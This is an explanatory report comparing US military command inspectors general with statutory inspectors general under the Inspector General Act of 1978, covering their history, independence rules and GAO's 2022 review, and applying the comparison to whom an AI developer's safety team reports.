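# Military and statutory inspectors general as models for internal AI safety oversight

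## What are the two kinds of inspector general, and why did both arise?

An inspector general (IG) is an official who inspects, audits or investigates an organisation from inside it. The title comes from European armies. In 1668 France appointed one inspector general for infantry and another for cavalry, who reviewed the troops and reported to the king. The United States now has two kinds. A military IG works within the chain of command, for a commander or the head of an armed service. A statutory IG works inside a government agency under the Inspector General Act of 1978 or a similar law, and reports to both the head of the agency and Congress, which is known as dual reporting. The two kinds do much of the same daily work, such as taking complaints, interviewing people and writing up what they find, but they answer to different people. Companies that build advanced AI face a similar choice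 when they decide whom the people who check their models for danger should report to.

The US Air Force's 20th Fighter Wing has its own inspector general (IG) office. An airman who believes that a supervisor plays favourites can complain to it. The wing's IG is a command IG, a military IG on the staff of one commander. In 2022, Air Force policy required a command IG to get approval from the directing authority before opening an investigation. The directing authority is the official, usually the commander, who can order the investigation and set its scope. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the rule in *Military Inspectors General* (2022), after reviewing the IG offices of the wing and sixteen other commands.

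The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, has a statutory IG. When veterans were waiting too long for appointments, that IG audited waiting times across a region, inspected one hospital, and investigated employees at another facility who had allegedly manipulated the figures to meet their targets. The department's head could not have forbidden any of these reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), a primer by Congress's research staff, lists all three.

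### Conway, Steuben and Washington

Americans have disagreed over whom an IG should serve since the office began. On 29 October 1777 George Washington, commander of the Continental Army, asked a council of fourteen generals whether the army should have an inspector general. They agreed that it should, but they mostly wanted a drillmaster. The army's regiments had come from different states with different drills, and the adjutant general, the officer in charge of army administration, had no time to impose a single system.

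Congress wanted something else from the post. Many of its members distrusted standing armies on principle, and they were now paying for a large one. Washington's part of the army had not won a victory in 1777, while General Horatio Gates had won a famous one at Saratoga. That autumn Congress set up a new Board of War as its only official channel to the army, and soon made Gates the board's president. None of the board's members belonged to Washington's inner circle.

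On 13 December 1777 Congress created the office of inspector general and gave it to Thomas Conway, an Irish veteran of the French army known as a critic of Washington, promoting him over several more senior officers. According to *The Inspector General's Department*, a nineteenth-century history by Major J. P. Sanger, who held the same title, inspection reports went to the Board of War, while complaints and grievances went to Congress. According to the U.S. Army's official history of the Continental Army, the inspectors reported directly to Congress, bypassing the commander in chief. The two accounts are compatible because the board was an arm of Congress. The official history adds that Conway wanted to make the office the field agency of the board's president, who was by then Washington's chief rival.

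Washington's written objection to Conway came in a letter of 2 January 1778, after Congress had appointed Conway inspector general, though popular versions of the story have Congress overriding the objection. Washington told Congress that the generals had already planned for an inspector general and had a different foreign officer in mind, the Baron d'Arendt, who had first suggested the idea. Washington then declined to use Conway at all, so the new inspector general could report directly to Congress but had no role in the main army and very little to report. Conway offered to resign, apparently as a bargaining move, and Congress promptly accepted. Sanger dates the resignation to 28 April 1778.

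The reporting line may not be the only reason Washington refused to work with Conway. Conway was a partisan in a fight over who should run the war, and Washington might well have shut him out whoever he reported to. Still, the episode shows a weakness of any overseer with an outside patron. Congress could appoint an inspector, but it could not make the commander's officers cooperate.

Friedrich von Steuben had already taken over the job by the time Conway resigned. A former Prussian captain whose papers falsely listed him as a lieutenant general, he had reached the army's winter camp at Valley Forge in February, and Washington named him temporary inspector general on 28 March. Steuben personally drilled a model company, and its members and other selected officers taught the rest of the army. Congress confirmed him in the post on 5 May. His later inspections were famously thorough. An aide,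 William North, remembered Steuben and his assistants spending seven hours on one brigade of three small regiments, handling every musket and counting the flints.

Colonels and generals resented Steuben's power to call out their troops at will. Alexander Hamilton, then on Washington's staff, wrote that their jealousies "threatened to overturn the whole plan". In an order of 15 June 1778, Washington reduced the inspector's powers. Unit commanders would give the orders at drill, with the inspectors assisting, and Washington would approve every new rule before it went out. Sanger thought this restraint saved the office.

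Steuben proposed that the inspector general answer to the Board of War and report to both the board and Washington, the commander in chief, with Congress settling any disagreement between the commander and the inspector. He argued that the inspectors of France and Prussia answered only to the king, and he considered the board the nearest American equivalent to a king. Washington objected to any direct communication between the inspector and the board.

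The charter that Congress passed on 18 February 1779 was a compromise. Inspectors would work on the authority of the commander in chief or a regional commander, and their findings would go to both the officer who had ordered the inspection and the Board of War. According to the official history, the reports reached the board through the commanders. Washington therefore kept control of the inspections and of how the findings reached the board, but Congress kept its right to the findings. The U.S. Army's *IG History*, a short summary on an Army website, oversimplifies this outcome by treating it as a clear win for Washington, with IGs answerable only to the chain of command.

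Over the next century the Army gave commanders even more control over their IGs. In 1876 the Secretary of War ordered IGs in the field to report directly to the general commanding their unit. Until then, a commander could reasonably regard the inspector as a spy for headquarters. By 1940 every commander down to division level directly controlled an IG, and by 1945 the Army had about 3,000 IGs.

### The scandals behind the 1978 Act

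George Washington had wanted an inspector general to make the army's drill uniform. Civilian departments got theirs much later, in the 1970s, because Congress wanted to know where the money was going.

Before then, federal agencies sometimes had auditors and investigators, scattered among the offices they were supposed to check. Congress gave the State Department an "IG and Comptroller" in 1959. The Kennedy administration created an IG for the Department of Agriculture in 1962, the year of a scandal over Texas businessman Billie Sol Estes's dealings in federal farm programmes. But the model for the later law came from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which ran some of the government's largest spending programmes. Congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement there and weak audit and investigation units. A House committee recommended putting all of those units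 under one official who would report directly to the department's Secretary and run no programmes. Congress created that post by law in 1976, and its first holder estimated in the post's first annual report that the department was losing more than $7 billion a year to fraud, abuse and waste.

Two years later Congress extended the arrangement to twelve more agencies. The Senate committee behind the bill argued that even an honest auditor has an "inherent conflict of interest" when working for the person running a programme, because a bad finding embarrasses the boss. The bill therefore took auditing and investigation away from programme managers. At the Department of Transportation, for instance, the new IG took over audit and investigation units from the separate administrations for aviation, highways and urban transit, as well as the department's own.

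President Jimmy Carter signed the bill on 12 October 1978. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution recounts that he called it the "most important new tool" for seeing that public money was well spent. The Act required each IG to keep both the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" of serious problems. Congress thus regained the direct interest in an inspector's findings that it had asserted with Conway in 1777. It also gave the IGs legal powers that Conway had lacked, including a right to see the agency's records and a rule that the agency head could not stop an audit.

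### The Pentagon's separate path

All twelve agencies in the 1978 Act were civilian. The Act placed a much lighter duty on the Department of Defense, the largest department. Until October 1982, its Secretary had to report to Congress every six months on the work of the department's existing audit, investigation and inspection units. The Secretary also had to appoint a task force, under a director from outside the department, to judge among other things whether those units were "sufficiently independent" to do their jobs.

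The Act does not explain the exception, but an existing dispute over secrecy was probably part of the reason. In July 1978 GAO told Congress, in its comments on *H.R. 8588, a Bill To Establish an Office of Inspector General* (1978), that it had struggled to get military IG reports because the Defense Department considered them confidential. The same comments discussed bringing the department under the bill. A military IG's report was a private document for the commander, while the new law was based on the opposite principle, that Congress should routinely hear about serious problems. Including the Defense Department would have meant choosing between the two approaches or finding a way to accommodate both.

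The Defense Department now has both kinds of inspector general. A House bill, the *Inspector General Act Amendments of 1980*, would have created a Defense IG with special provisions for the department, but Congress did not create the office until it amended the 1978 Act in September 1982. The DoD Office of Inspector General now conducts audits, evaluations and investigations across the department, while the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps have kept their own IGs, as have commanders throughout the services. A soldier with a complaint may therefore deal with either kind of office or, for some complaints, both. When a service member alleges punishment for whistleblowing, the department's statutory IG sees the complaint first and can either take the case or pass it to a military IG and review the result.

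### Names and numbers

In this report, "statutory IG" means only the independent kind, although the IGs of the Army, Navy and Air Force also rest on statute, in title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces. As GAO explains, the 1978 Act's requirements for independence do not apply to these service IGs, and the civilian secretary of each military department appoints that department's IG for a term of roughly three to four years. The Marine Corps IG and most command IGs have no statute of their own, since the services created those posts by administrative order. The Congressional Research Service leaves the service IGs out of its count of statutory IGs because their structure and powers are too different.

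| Kind | Legal basis | Who appoints | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory IGs | 1978 Act (63) or a separate law (7) | President with Senate consent (35) or agency head (35) | 70 (July 2026) |
| Service IGs | Title 10 for Army, Navy and Air Force; administrative order for the Marine Corps | Secretary of the military department; the Marine Corps IG is a Marine general on assignment to the Navy's IG | 4 (September 2022) |
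| Command IGs within the services | Administrative order | The commander or the service's personnel command | More than 390 (September 2022) |
| IGs of combatant commands, which direct forces from several services | Statute for some, administrative order for the rest | The commander or a personnel command | 11 (September 2022) |

These figures count inspectors general but not their staffs, so they are a poor guide to how much oversight each system provides. They do show how differently the two systems place their inspectors. The military system puts an inspector beside hundreds of individual commanders, and almost 3 million military and civilian personnel rely on it to handle their complaints. The statutory system generally has a single office for an entire agency. Half of the statutory IGs are appointed by the head of the body they oversee, so their independence has to come from something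 other than the appointment.

### The choice for an AI developer

An AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, is much smaller and simpler than a government department but has the same three positions to fill. The chief executive runs the company and has the main say over what it builds, what it spends and when it releases a model. The board of directors can appoint and dismiss the chief executive and is responsible for overseeing management, usually on behalf of the company's owners and sometimes for a stated public mission. Employees on the safety team assess the dangers of the company's models, such as whether one could help an attacker break into computer systems, and judge whether its precautions are good enough.

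Under the adviser model, which is roughly what Washington wanted from Steuben, the safety team could work for the chief executive, who would own its findings and decide what to do with them. Under the auditor model, which follows the Act of 1978, the team could choose what to examine and would have to report its findings to the board, and the chief executive could not stop it. A board is a weaker outside audience than Congress, since it is part of the company and cannot legislate. But the two old worries still broadly apply. A chief executive may shut out a safety team that looks like the board's informant, as Washington shut out Conway, and a safety team that depends on the chief executive may go easy on the chief executive's favourite project.

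## How does a military inspector general serve a commander?

A military IG finds out what is going on in a command and tells the commander privately. The U.S. Army's *Inspector General Activities and Procedures* (2020), better known as Army Regulation 20-1, is the rulebook for every IG in that service. It describes IGs as extending the "eyes, ears, voice, and conscience" of their commanders.

The Army does not define "eyes", "ears", "voice" and "conscience" separately, but an IG's duties fit them fairly well. As eyes and ears, IGs move around the command and report what they notice, often in conversation. As a voice, they explain Army policy to units that have misunderstood it, although they cannot give orders beyond what their rank allows. As a conscience, which is the hardest role, the IG must give the commander honest impressions of every aspect of the command, and must also be fair enough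 that soldiers keep bringing complaints even when they think the commander is "part of the problem".

The commander writes the command IG's performance evaluation. Among more senior IGs, only The Inspector General, the Army's top IG, can give the command IG tasks, and normally does so through the commander. The U.S. Army presents this as a form of independence, because the commander alone controls the IG's office and no outsider can influence its staff, budget or work. The command IG is still not independent of the commander.

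The Army is the model's main defender, and its case rests on access, speed and a leader who wants the answer. The commander grants the IG "unlimited access to information" and treats the IG as a confidant with whom to discuss, "with complete trust, any aspect of the command". The Army argues that written reports are "often not practical" for urgent matters because the commander needs to hear quickly enough to act. The commander who asked the question can also order the remedy. In Ruyle (2020), *Inspector General releases updated regulation and guides*, Colonel Scott Kirkpatrick, a former command IG who ran the Army's IG school, spoke of IGs doing their duties "in support of the priorities of our Directing Authorities and our Army".

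An inspector general's usefulness depends on the commander. The U.S. Army warns that commanders who do not understand the inspector general system may end up "misusing—or simply not using—their IGs".

### The four functions

Army IGs have four functions: inspections, assistance, investigations, and teaching and training. The Army's 2025 competition for IG of the year tested entrants on all four, according to *Trio crowned Inspectors General of the Year* (Ruyle, 2025).

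The Army considers inspections the most important of an IG's functions. In a typical one, the IG takes a problem that recurs across several units, such as late repairs, and looks for the cause. The IG does not assume that the units are at fault, since the rule they are breaking may be out of date. The commander must approve the plan and sign a directive before the IG can start. Afterwards the IG checks whether anyone carried out the recommendations. If the commander lacks the power to fix the problem, the IG or the commander refers it to a higher headquarters. An IG office should expect to finish at least four of these inspections a year, but the actual number depends on the size of its staff and the commander's priorities.

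Assistance means helping someone with a problem, such as missing pay. Army IGs use assistance for an "issue", which is a problem with no named wrongdoer, and investigations for an "allegation", which is a claim that a particular person did something improper. IGs do most of their teaching and training during their other work. For example, an inspector who finds that a unit does not know a rule explains the rule and the reason for it. IGs also help units rebuild their routines after a deployment.

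An IG below Army headquarters may not formally agree or disagree with a draft policy. The IG can point out that the draft conflicts with an existing regulation or is hard to understand, but the official response is "reviewed with comments". The U.S. Army worries that an IG who endorsed a policy might later have to inspect whether units comply with it. If the policy turned out to be flawed, any attempt by the IG to correct it could look like a cover-up.

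### Who chooses the IG, and who owns the findings

A commander has a lot of influence over who becomes the command IG but does not make the final decision. The Army's personnel command can propose an officer, or the commander can nominate one from inside the command. The Army encourages commanders to nominate people who have their "complete confidence". The Army's Inspector General approves or rejects every soldier nominated, and those approved must complete a three-week course. The commander should then swear in the command IG, preferably in front of a large part of the command. The command IG hires civilian staff locally.

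A commander can dismiss a military inspector general (IG) for "lost faith and confidence" without The Inspector General's approval, and only has to report the dismissal immediately. The commander does need approval to end an IG's tour early for an ordinary reason, such as sending the officer to a professional course.

All Army IG records legally belong to the Secretary of the Army, the service's civilian head, rather than to the commander the IG advises, and The Inspector General controls their release. A commander may read an investigation report but cannot pass it to anyone else without permission from The Inspector General's office. The commander can send reports on problems across several units to any part of the Army that needs them. The commander also decides whether to accept the findings and what to do about them, which in practice matters more than who owns the records.

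### One complaint, from intake to closure

Suppose a soldier in an Army division believes that her company commander, a captain, gives the worst weekend duties to people he dislikes. A division is normally the lowest level of the Army with its own command inspector general (IG), whose directing authority is the general who commands it.

A soldier with a complaint can call, write to or visit the inspector general (IG). The IG records the complaint in an IG database and asks whether she has raised it with her chain of command, because the Army wants commanders to have the first chance to solve problems. She can decline to go to them. The IG is allowed to promise her only that the matter will be looked into.

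The complaint can end almost immediately. The IG does not have to take it if the soldier waited more than a year after learning of the problem, or if the events are more than three years old. Serious crimes go to criminal investigators. If the Army already has an appeal procedure for the matter, the IG checks only whether the procedure was fair. The command IG can also classify an accusation as a minor infraction, such as failing to return a salute, and settle it with advice. The soldier's complaint would probably not count as minor, because the alleged favouritism harmed other people.

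The IG then conducts a preliminary inquiry. As GAO describes it, the IG interviews the complainant, gathers some evidence, consults a lawyer, and works out whether the case needs an investigation and who should do it. The IG should generally finish within 30 days of receiving the complaint.

At this point, the IG will often refer even a serious allegation to the command. The U.S. Army requires its IGs to offer the command a chance to deal with an allegation first, and if the command decides to investigate, the IG does not. Here, the captain's superior might appoint an officer to look into the duty rosters. (The Army changed its rules for these command investigations in June 2025, as Bracknell discusses in *The Army’s ‘New’ Investigative Standards Are Not New at All*.) The IG waits for the result, checks that it answers every allegation with evidence, and then closes the case as "command referred"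 without recording whether the allegation was true.

An IG who finds the command's answer inadequate can take the dispute to the next higher commander, and then to the next higher IG. Each commander along the way can decide that enough has been done. The Inspector General can still order an investigation over a commander's objection.

If the command does not take the case, the division's IG can open a formal investigation only with a written order signed by the general. The Army advises commanders to choose an IG investigation when a case needs "extreme discretion" or when a command investigation is unlikely to work well. Less serious matters can be handled through an informal version, the investigative inquiry. The regulation is inconsistent about these inquiries. One paragraph allows all IGs to conduct them without the commander's written permission, while another allows command IGs to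 order them only with written authority.

Once the investigation has begun, the general cannot end it unless The Inspector General agrees. The IG tells the captain and the captain's superior about the allegation, then takes recorded testimony under oath. The captain may stay silent, but soldiers who are only witnesses usually have to answer questions. The IG must also give the captain a chance to respond to any damaging information before it goes into the final report. The IG then finds the allegation "substantiated" or "not substantiated" based on the balance of credible evidence, since the Army does not allow "partially substantiated". According to GAO, full investigations generally finish within 90 to 180 days of the complaint.

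The command's lawyers then check whether the evidence supports the finding, and the report goes to the general, who can approve or reject all or part of it. After a rejection, the IG must investigate further "in order to obtain approval", in the U.S. Army's words. If that fails, the IG should ask a higher IG for guidance. The general therefore controls the start and end of the investigation, but not the work in between.

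After approving the report, the general decides what to do about the captain. The IG is normally not allowed to recommend punishment. The IG writes to the captain with the result and to the soldier with the parts that directly affect her, then closes the case. If the soldier is dissatisfied, she can go to the next higher IG. Complaints about the IG's own commander, about generals and about punishment for whistleblowing go through separate procedures.

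### Why soldiers might talk to the IG

The Army tries to make it safe to be honest with an IG, starting with the location of the office. It should be in a busy place where a visitor will not stand out, rather than beside the headquarters or somewhere remote.

IGs must do as much as they can to protect the identity of anyone who talks to them, but they may never promise confidentiality, and they have no legal privilege like a lawyer's. The U.S. Army describes a "triangle of confidentiality" made up of the IG, the commander and the person who came forward. The IG can generally share even the most sensitive information with the commander, including names, but does not have to reveal a source who is not relevant. In an investigation, the IG can normally give the commander the complainant's name without the complainant's consent. If the complaint is about the commander, the IG must keep the confidential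 details from the commander and report them to someone above the commander.

Confidentiality protects most complainants from their sergeant, their colleagues and the rest of the commander's staff, but gives them much less protection from the commander. It also weakens when the IG refers an allegation to the command, because the investigating officer receives the complainant's supporting documents, which may identify her.

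Limits on punishment are also meant to encourage honesty. A commander cannot use an IG's records to punish anyone without permission from The Inspector General or one of the Army's four most senior leaders. A commander who asks for permission must explain why the command did not run its own investigation and why running one now would be too burdensome or pointless. The commander may still speak to the offender privately, or use the IG's report to justify a command investigation, which can lead to punishment. The U.S. Army makes an exception for some confirmed cases of whistleblower reprisal.

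The protection for the accused is incomplete. Army headquarters checks IG records before senior officials receive promotions or new assignments, and it can delay a soldier's promotion while an IG investigation is open. An officer may reasonably see such a delay as little different from a punishment.

Inspections have a stronger safeguard. When an IG studies a problem across several units, the report may list the units visited in an appendix but cannot link any of them to a finding. IGs do not rate units as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and commanders may not use the results to reward, punish or compare them. A unit that admits its repair records are a mess should not suffer for it. The drawback for the commander is that the report may explain why repairs are late without identifying the worst unit.

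The Army allows exceptions to anonymity when it would be dangerous or pointless. An IG who finds a serious safety problem immediately gives the responsible commander all the details. An inspection of a single unit necessarily identifies that unit, so normally only its commander and the directing authority receive the report.

These rules are sensible because people hide problems from anyone who might punish them. However, Regulation 20-1 contains no figures on whether soldiers speak more freely as a result.

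### The short tour

Most military IGs do the job only once. GAO found that the services treat it as a temporary assignment of about 24 to 36 months, after which the IG returns to an ordinary military career. The Army normally limits the assignment to 36 months, with a possible fourth year.

The U.S. Army rotates officers through IG positions for practical reasons. An IG who has recently served in a unit knows how units work now, and returning to the ranks keeps the officer competitive for promotion and spreads IG skills through the Army. Civilian staff provide continuity. IG officials told GAO that civilian investigators stay for an average of 5 to 20 years, depending on the service.

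The short tour can also discourage candor. The IG will soon need another assignment, and the commander who receives the IG's bad news also evaluates the IG. A commander who values bad news may reward the IG for reporting it, but an ambitious officer has a reason to be careful about what to tell a defensive commander.

### What GAO found in 2022

GAO's September 2022 study is the most detailed outside examination of these arrangements. GAO staff visited 21 IG offices, some of them virtually: the four service IGs, sixteen command IGs and the IG of one combatant command, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. They chose the offices for variety in size, staffing and location, not at random, so the results cannot show how common any problem is among the services' hundreds of command IGs.

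GAO's judgement was favourable overall. It found that the offices had adequate procedures for taking complaints, deciding how to handle them, investigating and checking the quality of the work. The Air Force and Navy reported receiving tens of thousands of complaints a year, and the Army and Marine Corps around 2,000. All four service IGs reported that fewer than 10% of complaints led to an IG investigation.

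That figure means that the IG usually sorts complaints and passes them on. It is not evidence that commanders were suppressing complaints, since many people need only advice or a telephone number, and others bring matters that belong to another office, such as crimes or sexual harassment. Some of the offices GAO visited followed referred complaints to their conclusion, while others closed their files as soon as they had made the referral.

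GAO's main criticism was about who can start an investigation. Of the four services, only the Navy had policies that supported its command IGs' independence in opening one. The Army and Air Force required written approval. Marine Corps policy did not cover this, but officials there expected a command IG to ask the commander's permission. Indo-Pacific Command also lacked policies supporting its command IG's independence. The service IGs at the top of each system could open investigations without anyone's permission.

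The services replied that a command IG whose commander refuses to allow an investigation can take the complaint to the service IG. GAO answered that the services had not written this option into their policies. Several service IGs also said they had never heard of a commander preventing an investigation. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a service IG would probably learn of a refusal only if the command IG reported it.

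Some IG offices rarely conducted investigations. Staff at one Army office assumed that if a suitable complaint came in, the commander would order a command investigation instead of using the IG. An Air Force office had not conducted an investigation since 2014, and its staff said they would have to consult the manual if asked to do one. Two other Air Force offices had gone three years without a formal investigation. Given this lack of practice, GAO also criticised the Army, Navy and Air Force for not properly requiring or tracking refresher training for all their investigators.

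GAO made seven recommendations, four on refused investigations and three on training. By May 2025 the military had carried out five of them, according to GAO's records. The other two were for the Army, which had agreed with them in 2022, but the Defense Department had given GAO no update.

| Organisation | When a commander refuses an investigation | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Army | No change reported by May 2025 | No change reported by May 2025 |
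| Air Force | The case goes to the next higher IG (January 2024) | Commands report twice a year how many IGs are up to date (January 2024) |
| Marine Corps | Matters affecting a command IG's independence go to the Marine Corps IG (January 2025) | No recommendation |
| Indo-Pacific Command | The IG tells the complainant about the Defense Department IG's hotline (June 2024) | No recommendation |
| Navy | No recommendation | Staff renew their certification every three years (June 2022) |

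GAO recommended that Indo-Pacific Command's IG send refused complaints to the Defense Department's IG. The new rule instead leaves complainants to decide whether to try again. GAO nevertheless counts the recommendation as implemented.

GAO did not ask the services to let command IGs open investigations on their own authority, so its recommendations left the IG as an adviser to the commander. The recommendations provide another route for a complaint after a commander has refused to allow an investigation, but they do little in a command where the IG never requests one.

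## How does a statutory inspector general stay at arm's length from an agency?

The head of a civilian agency cannot stop a statutory IG from opening an investigation, whereas an Army commander can refuse to let a command IG open one. This rule dates from the Inspector General Act of 1978, which Congress substantially amended in 1988, 2008, 2016 and 2022. The Act is now codified at sections 401 to 424 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code. None of those sections defines independence, but as the Congressional Research Service points out, IGs derive it from several provisions, each of which makes a particular kind of pressure harder to apply.

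### Choosing and supervising the IG

In the large departments, the President nominates the IG and the Senate must confirm the nominee, because an agency head might choose someone unlikely to challenge the agency. The President must choose "without regard to political affiliation", on the basis of integrity and proven ability in a field such as auditing, law or investigations. A council of all the statutory IGs recommends candidates. A president can still nominate an ally, since integrity is a matter of opinion, but the Senate can reject the nominee.

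The IG reports to the agency head and works under the head's "general supervision". The head can delegate that supervision only to the second-in-command, so the official who runs a department's loan programme, for example, cannot supervise the IG. The U.S. Code also greatly limits this supervision. Neither the head nor the deputy may prevent the IG from starting, carrying out or finishing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena. The head can still ask for a review or dispute its findings.

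A boss can also influence people through their pay. Congress set the salary of presidentially appointed IGs by formula and barred every IG under the Inspector General Act from taking a cash bonus. A command IG, by contrast, depends on the commander for a performance evaluation.

### Staff, records and money

Each IG hires their own staff. Under some personnel laws, including those on senior executives, the office counts as a separate agency headed by the IG. The IG must also take legal advice from a lawyer who reports to an IG, because the agency's lawyers might read the IG's powers narrowly. These rules keep the agency's managers from filling the office with their own people, though perhaps not as well as they once did. The Congressional Research Service cites recent reports that some IG offices now have political appointees in management positions, a marked departure from past practice.

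An IG is entitled to see all the agency's records on its programmes, regardless of other laws, unless Congress has passed a law that expressly mentions IGs and limits their access. The IG can subpoena documents from outsiders such as contractors but must use other methods to get them from federal agencies. If an official unreasonably refuses to hand over a file, the U.S. Code requires the IG to report the refusal to the agency head without delay. That remedy is weak if the head is behind the refusal, and the IG's leverage then comes from telling Congress. The agency supplies the IG's offices and equipment.

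People who complain to a statutory IG get more protection from their superiors than soldiers who complain to a command IG do. A command IG can normally give the commander a complainant's name. A statutory IG may not reveal an employee's identity without the employee's consent, unless the IG decides that disclosure is unavoidable during the investigation. The U.S. Code also forbids IG offices from giving Congress or the public information that identifies a whistleblower who has not consented.

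An agency head who cannot stop an audit might try to cut the IG's budget. The IG sends a budget estimate to the agency head, who sends the President a funding request along with any comments from the IG. The President's budget must then show Congress both the IG's original estimate and the amount the President requests. If the IG thinks the President's figure would "substantially inhibit" the work, the budget must include that objection. These rules don't prevent a cut, but they let Congress know about it in advance. At least one congressional committee has questioned whether the President was consistently following them.

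Most presidentially appointed IGs have their own appropriations account. According to an older Congressional Research Service report, *Statutory Offices of Inspector General*, this stops agency administrators from limiting or transferring the funds once Congress has approved them.

### Telling Congress

Every six months the IG writes a report on the office's work. The agency head must send it to Congress within 30 days and may add comments but not change it. The report must describe any attempt by the agency to interfere with the IG's independence, for example by restricting the IG's budget or delaying access to information. An agency head who obstructs an IG therefore has to send Congress the IG's account of the obstruction.

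Most findings become public quickly. An IG sends any document recommending a change to the agency head and the relevant congressional committees. The IG must post it online within three days of giving the head the final version, leaving out anything the law keeps confidential. An Army commander who receives an inspection report has no such deadline for publishing it.

The White House can delay the money that inspectors general need to publish their reports. In September 2025 its budget office withheld funds from the council of inspectors general, which runs a shared website for the reports. That site and the websites of several inspector general offices went offline until the money arrived in November, and the public lost some of the online forms for reporting fraud.

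IGs report emergencies through the "seven-day letter". An IG who learns of "particularly serious or flagrant problems" must report them immediately to the agency head, who must pass the report to Congress within seven calendar days. The head hears first and can attach a reply, so the agency can start fixing the problem or explain it. But the head cannot withhold the report from Congress while deciding what to do.

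### Notice before removal

The President can remove a presidentially appointed IG without proving misconduct, but must write to both houses of Congress at least 30 days beforehand with the "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2025). If anyone is investigating the IG in connection with the removal, the letter must identify the investigators and, if they have finished, include their findings.

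Congress added the requirement for detail in December 2022. Before then, it had required only "reasons". The printed Code still has the old wording in its main text, with the amendment in a note, because Congress re-enacted the whole chapter from a 2021 version four days after amending it.

The 2022 amendments also addressed two ways a president could get around the rule. The first was to put an IG on leave instead of removing them, which now normally requires 15 days' notice to Congress. The second was to replace a troublesome IG with a loyal temporary one. Now the IG's deputy usually takes over, and the President can substitute only someone with recent experience in an IG office, after another 30 days' notice.

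Advance notice of an IG's removal gives Congress time to object but no power to keep the IG in office. The requirement also works only if the President follows it, and President Trump removed a group of IGs in January 2025 without giving notice.

### Why an IG cannot run a programme

An agency head may move other offices into the IG's office if their work is related, with one exception. The U.S. Code bars the head from transferring "program operating responsibilities" to the IG. A matching rule covers the smaller agencies that appoint their own IGs.

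The Department of Labor's Job Corps, a training programme, illustrates why an IG should not run the programmes it audits. In 2018 the department's IG concluded that Job Corps could not show that it helped people into meaningful jobs related to their training. The IG attributed this to staff who had not followed the programme's policies and to a poor service for moving trainees into work. If the IG had been running that service, its auditors would have been reporting on their own office's failure, with their reputations at stake. Even scrupulously honest auditors might have missed the problem, because they would have audited the service with the same assumptions they had used to design it.

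The Army bars its lower-level IGs from endorsing draft policies because of a similar worry. Statutory IGs have more freedom to comment. The U.S. Code requires them to review existing and proposed laws and regulations that affect the agency and to make recommendations. Someone else decides whether to take the advice and then has to make the policy work.

Managers still need their own staff to check their programmes. When a new IG took over the Internal Revenue Service's inspection office under a 1998 law, Congress let the IRS commissioner keep up to 300 internal audit positions for management's use.

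### Recommendations without orders

A statutory IG cannot order an agency to change anything. In 1978 the U.S. Congress told IGs to "recommend corrective action" and to report on the agency's progress. This limit follows from the ban on IGs running programmes, because an IG who could order a programme to change its procedures would be partly in charge of it.

After an audit, the agency has six months to decide what to do about each finding and recommendation, and twelve months from the date of the report to finish doing it. If it misses the second deadline, the IG must list the matter in every semiannual report until the agency is done. But the agency can decide that no action is necessary, and under the U.S. Code that decision closes the matter.

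An inspector general (IG) cannot prosecute anyone and must report suspected federal crimes to the Attorney General. With the Attorney General's authorisation, an IG's agents may carry guns and make arrests. But the IG cannot make the agency cancel a contract, even if those agents have arrested the contractor.

An IG's influence depends on whether anyone reads its reports and cares about them. An agency head who rejects a good recommendation risks embarrassment and questions from Congress. If Congress is not interested, the head may lose nothing by ignoring the IG.

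### Presidential and agency appointees

Under the 1978 Act, the President appoints 33 IGs and agencies appoint 30. Most of the agency-appointed IGs work at smaller bodies such as the Peace Corps and the Federal Trade Commission. Both groups control their own investigations and report to Congress, but they do not have the same level of security.

| | Presidential appointees (33) | Agency appointees (30) |
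|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the IG | The President | The agency head; a board needs a two-thirds majority |
| Notice to Congress before removal | 30 days, with detailed reasons | 30 days, with detailed reasons |
| Where the IG's money sits | Separate account | The agency's own account |
| Can the agency head stop an audit? | No, apart from some national security exceptions | No, apart from some national security exceptions |

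As general counsel of GAO, Gary Kepplinger argued that an IG is more independent the further the appointing official is from the agency. Others reply that a presidential appointment can politicise the job. It can also leave the job empty, since the Senate has to confirm a successor. The Congressional Research Service reports persistently high IG vacancies in 2025 and 2026. Observers disagree about how much an acting IG can do, and some worry that one who wants the permanent job will avoid upsetting the people who decide who gets it.

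An IG's independence also depends on who heads the agency. The director of the Peace Corps appoints its IG and can remove that IG without anyone else's agreement. At an agency run by a board, a chair who wanted to remove the IG would have to persuade two-thirds of the members. The Postal Service's governors appoint their IG for seven years and can remove the IG only for cause, such as neglect of duty. At least seven of the nine governors and three members of the commission that regulates the Postal Service must agree in writing. The Postal Service's IG is therefore harder to dismiss than the IG of any cabinet department, despite being appointed by the agency. However, the governors, unlike most agency heads, can stop the IG's work on certain sensitive subjects, such as undercover operations.

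AmeriCorps, the federal agency for volunteering, has a chief executive and a board, much like a company. The President appoints its IG, who reports serious problems to the chief executive. Under the U.S. Code, the chief executive must tell the board no later than the day the IG makes the report. Some audit reports also go on the agenda of the next board meeting, which the chief executive must attend to answer questions. An AI developer could adopt both rules for its safety team without changing who employs the team.

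### The Defense Secretary's power to stop an audit

The Secretary of Defense can stop the Defense Department's IG from doing certain work. The power applies to audits, investigations and subpoenas that require access to any of five kinds of information:

- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence
- counterintelligence
- criminal investigations related to national security that other parts of the department are conducting
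- anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security

For this work, the IG is under the Secretary's "authority, direction, and control", which is much tighter than general supervision. The Secretary may forbid the IG to start or finish the work, or to see the information, if the Secretary decides this is necessary to preserve national security interests. The U.S. Code then requires the IG to tell the relevant committees of Congress within 30 days. The Secretary has another 30 days to send them the reasons.

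Unlike a commander who turns down a command IG, the Secretary must explain to Congress any decision to block an audit, and so may hesitate to block one for a bad reason. But the last of the five categories is broad enough to cover much of what the department does, and Congress may wait two months for an explanation, by which time the evidence may be stale.

The Secretary has a similar power over the IGs of four defence intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, but the deadline for explaining the decision to Congress is much shorter, at seven days. The IG can send the committees a response.

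Congress also protected the Defense IG by barring members of the armed forces, including reservists, from the post. Unlike a command IG, the Defense IG has no next military posting to worry about.

### Should an IG help the agency?

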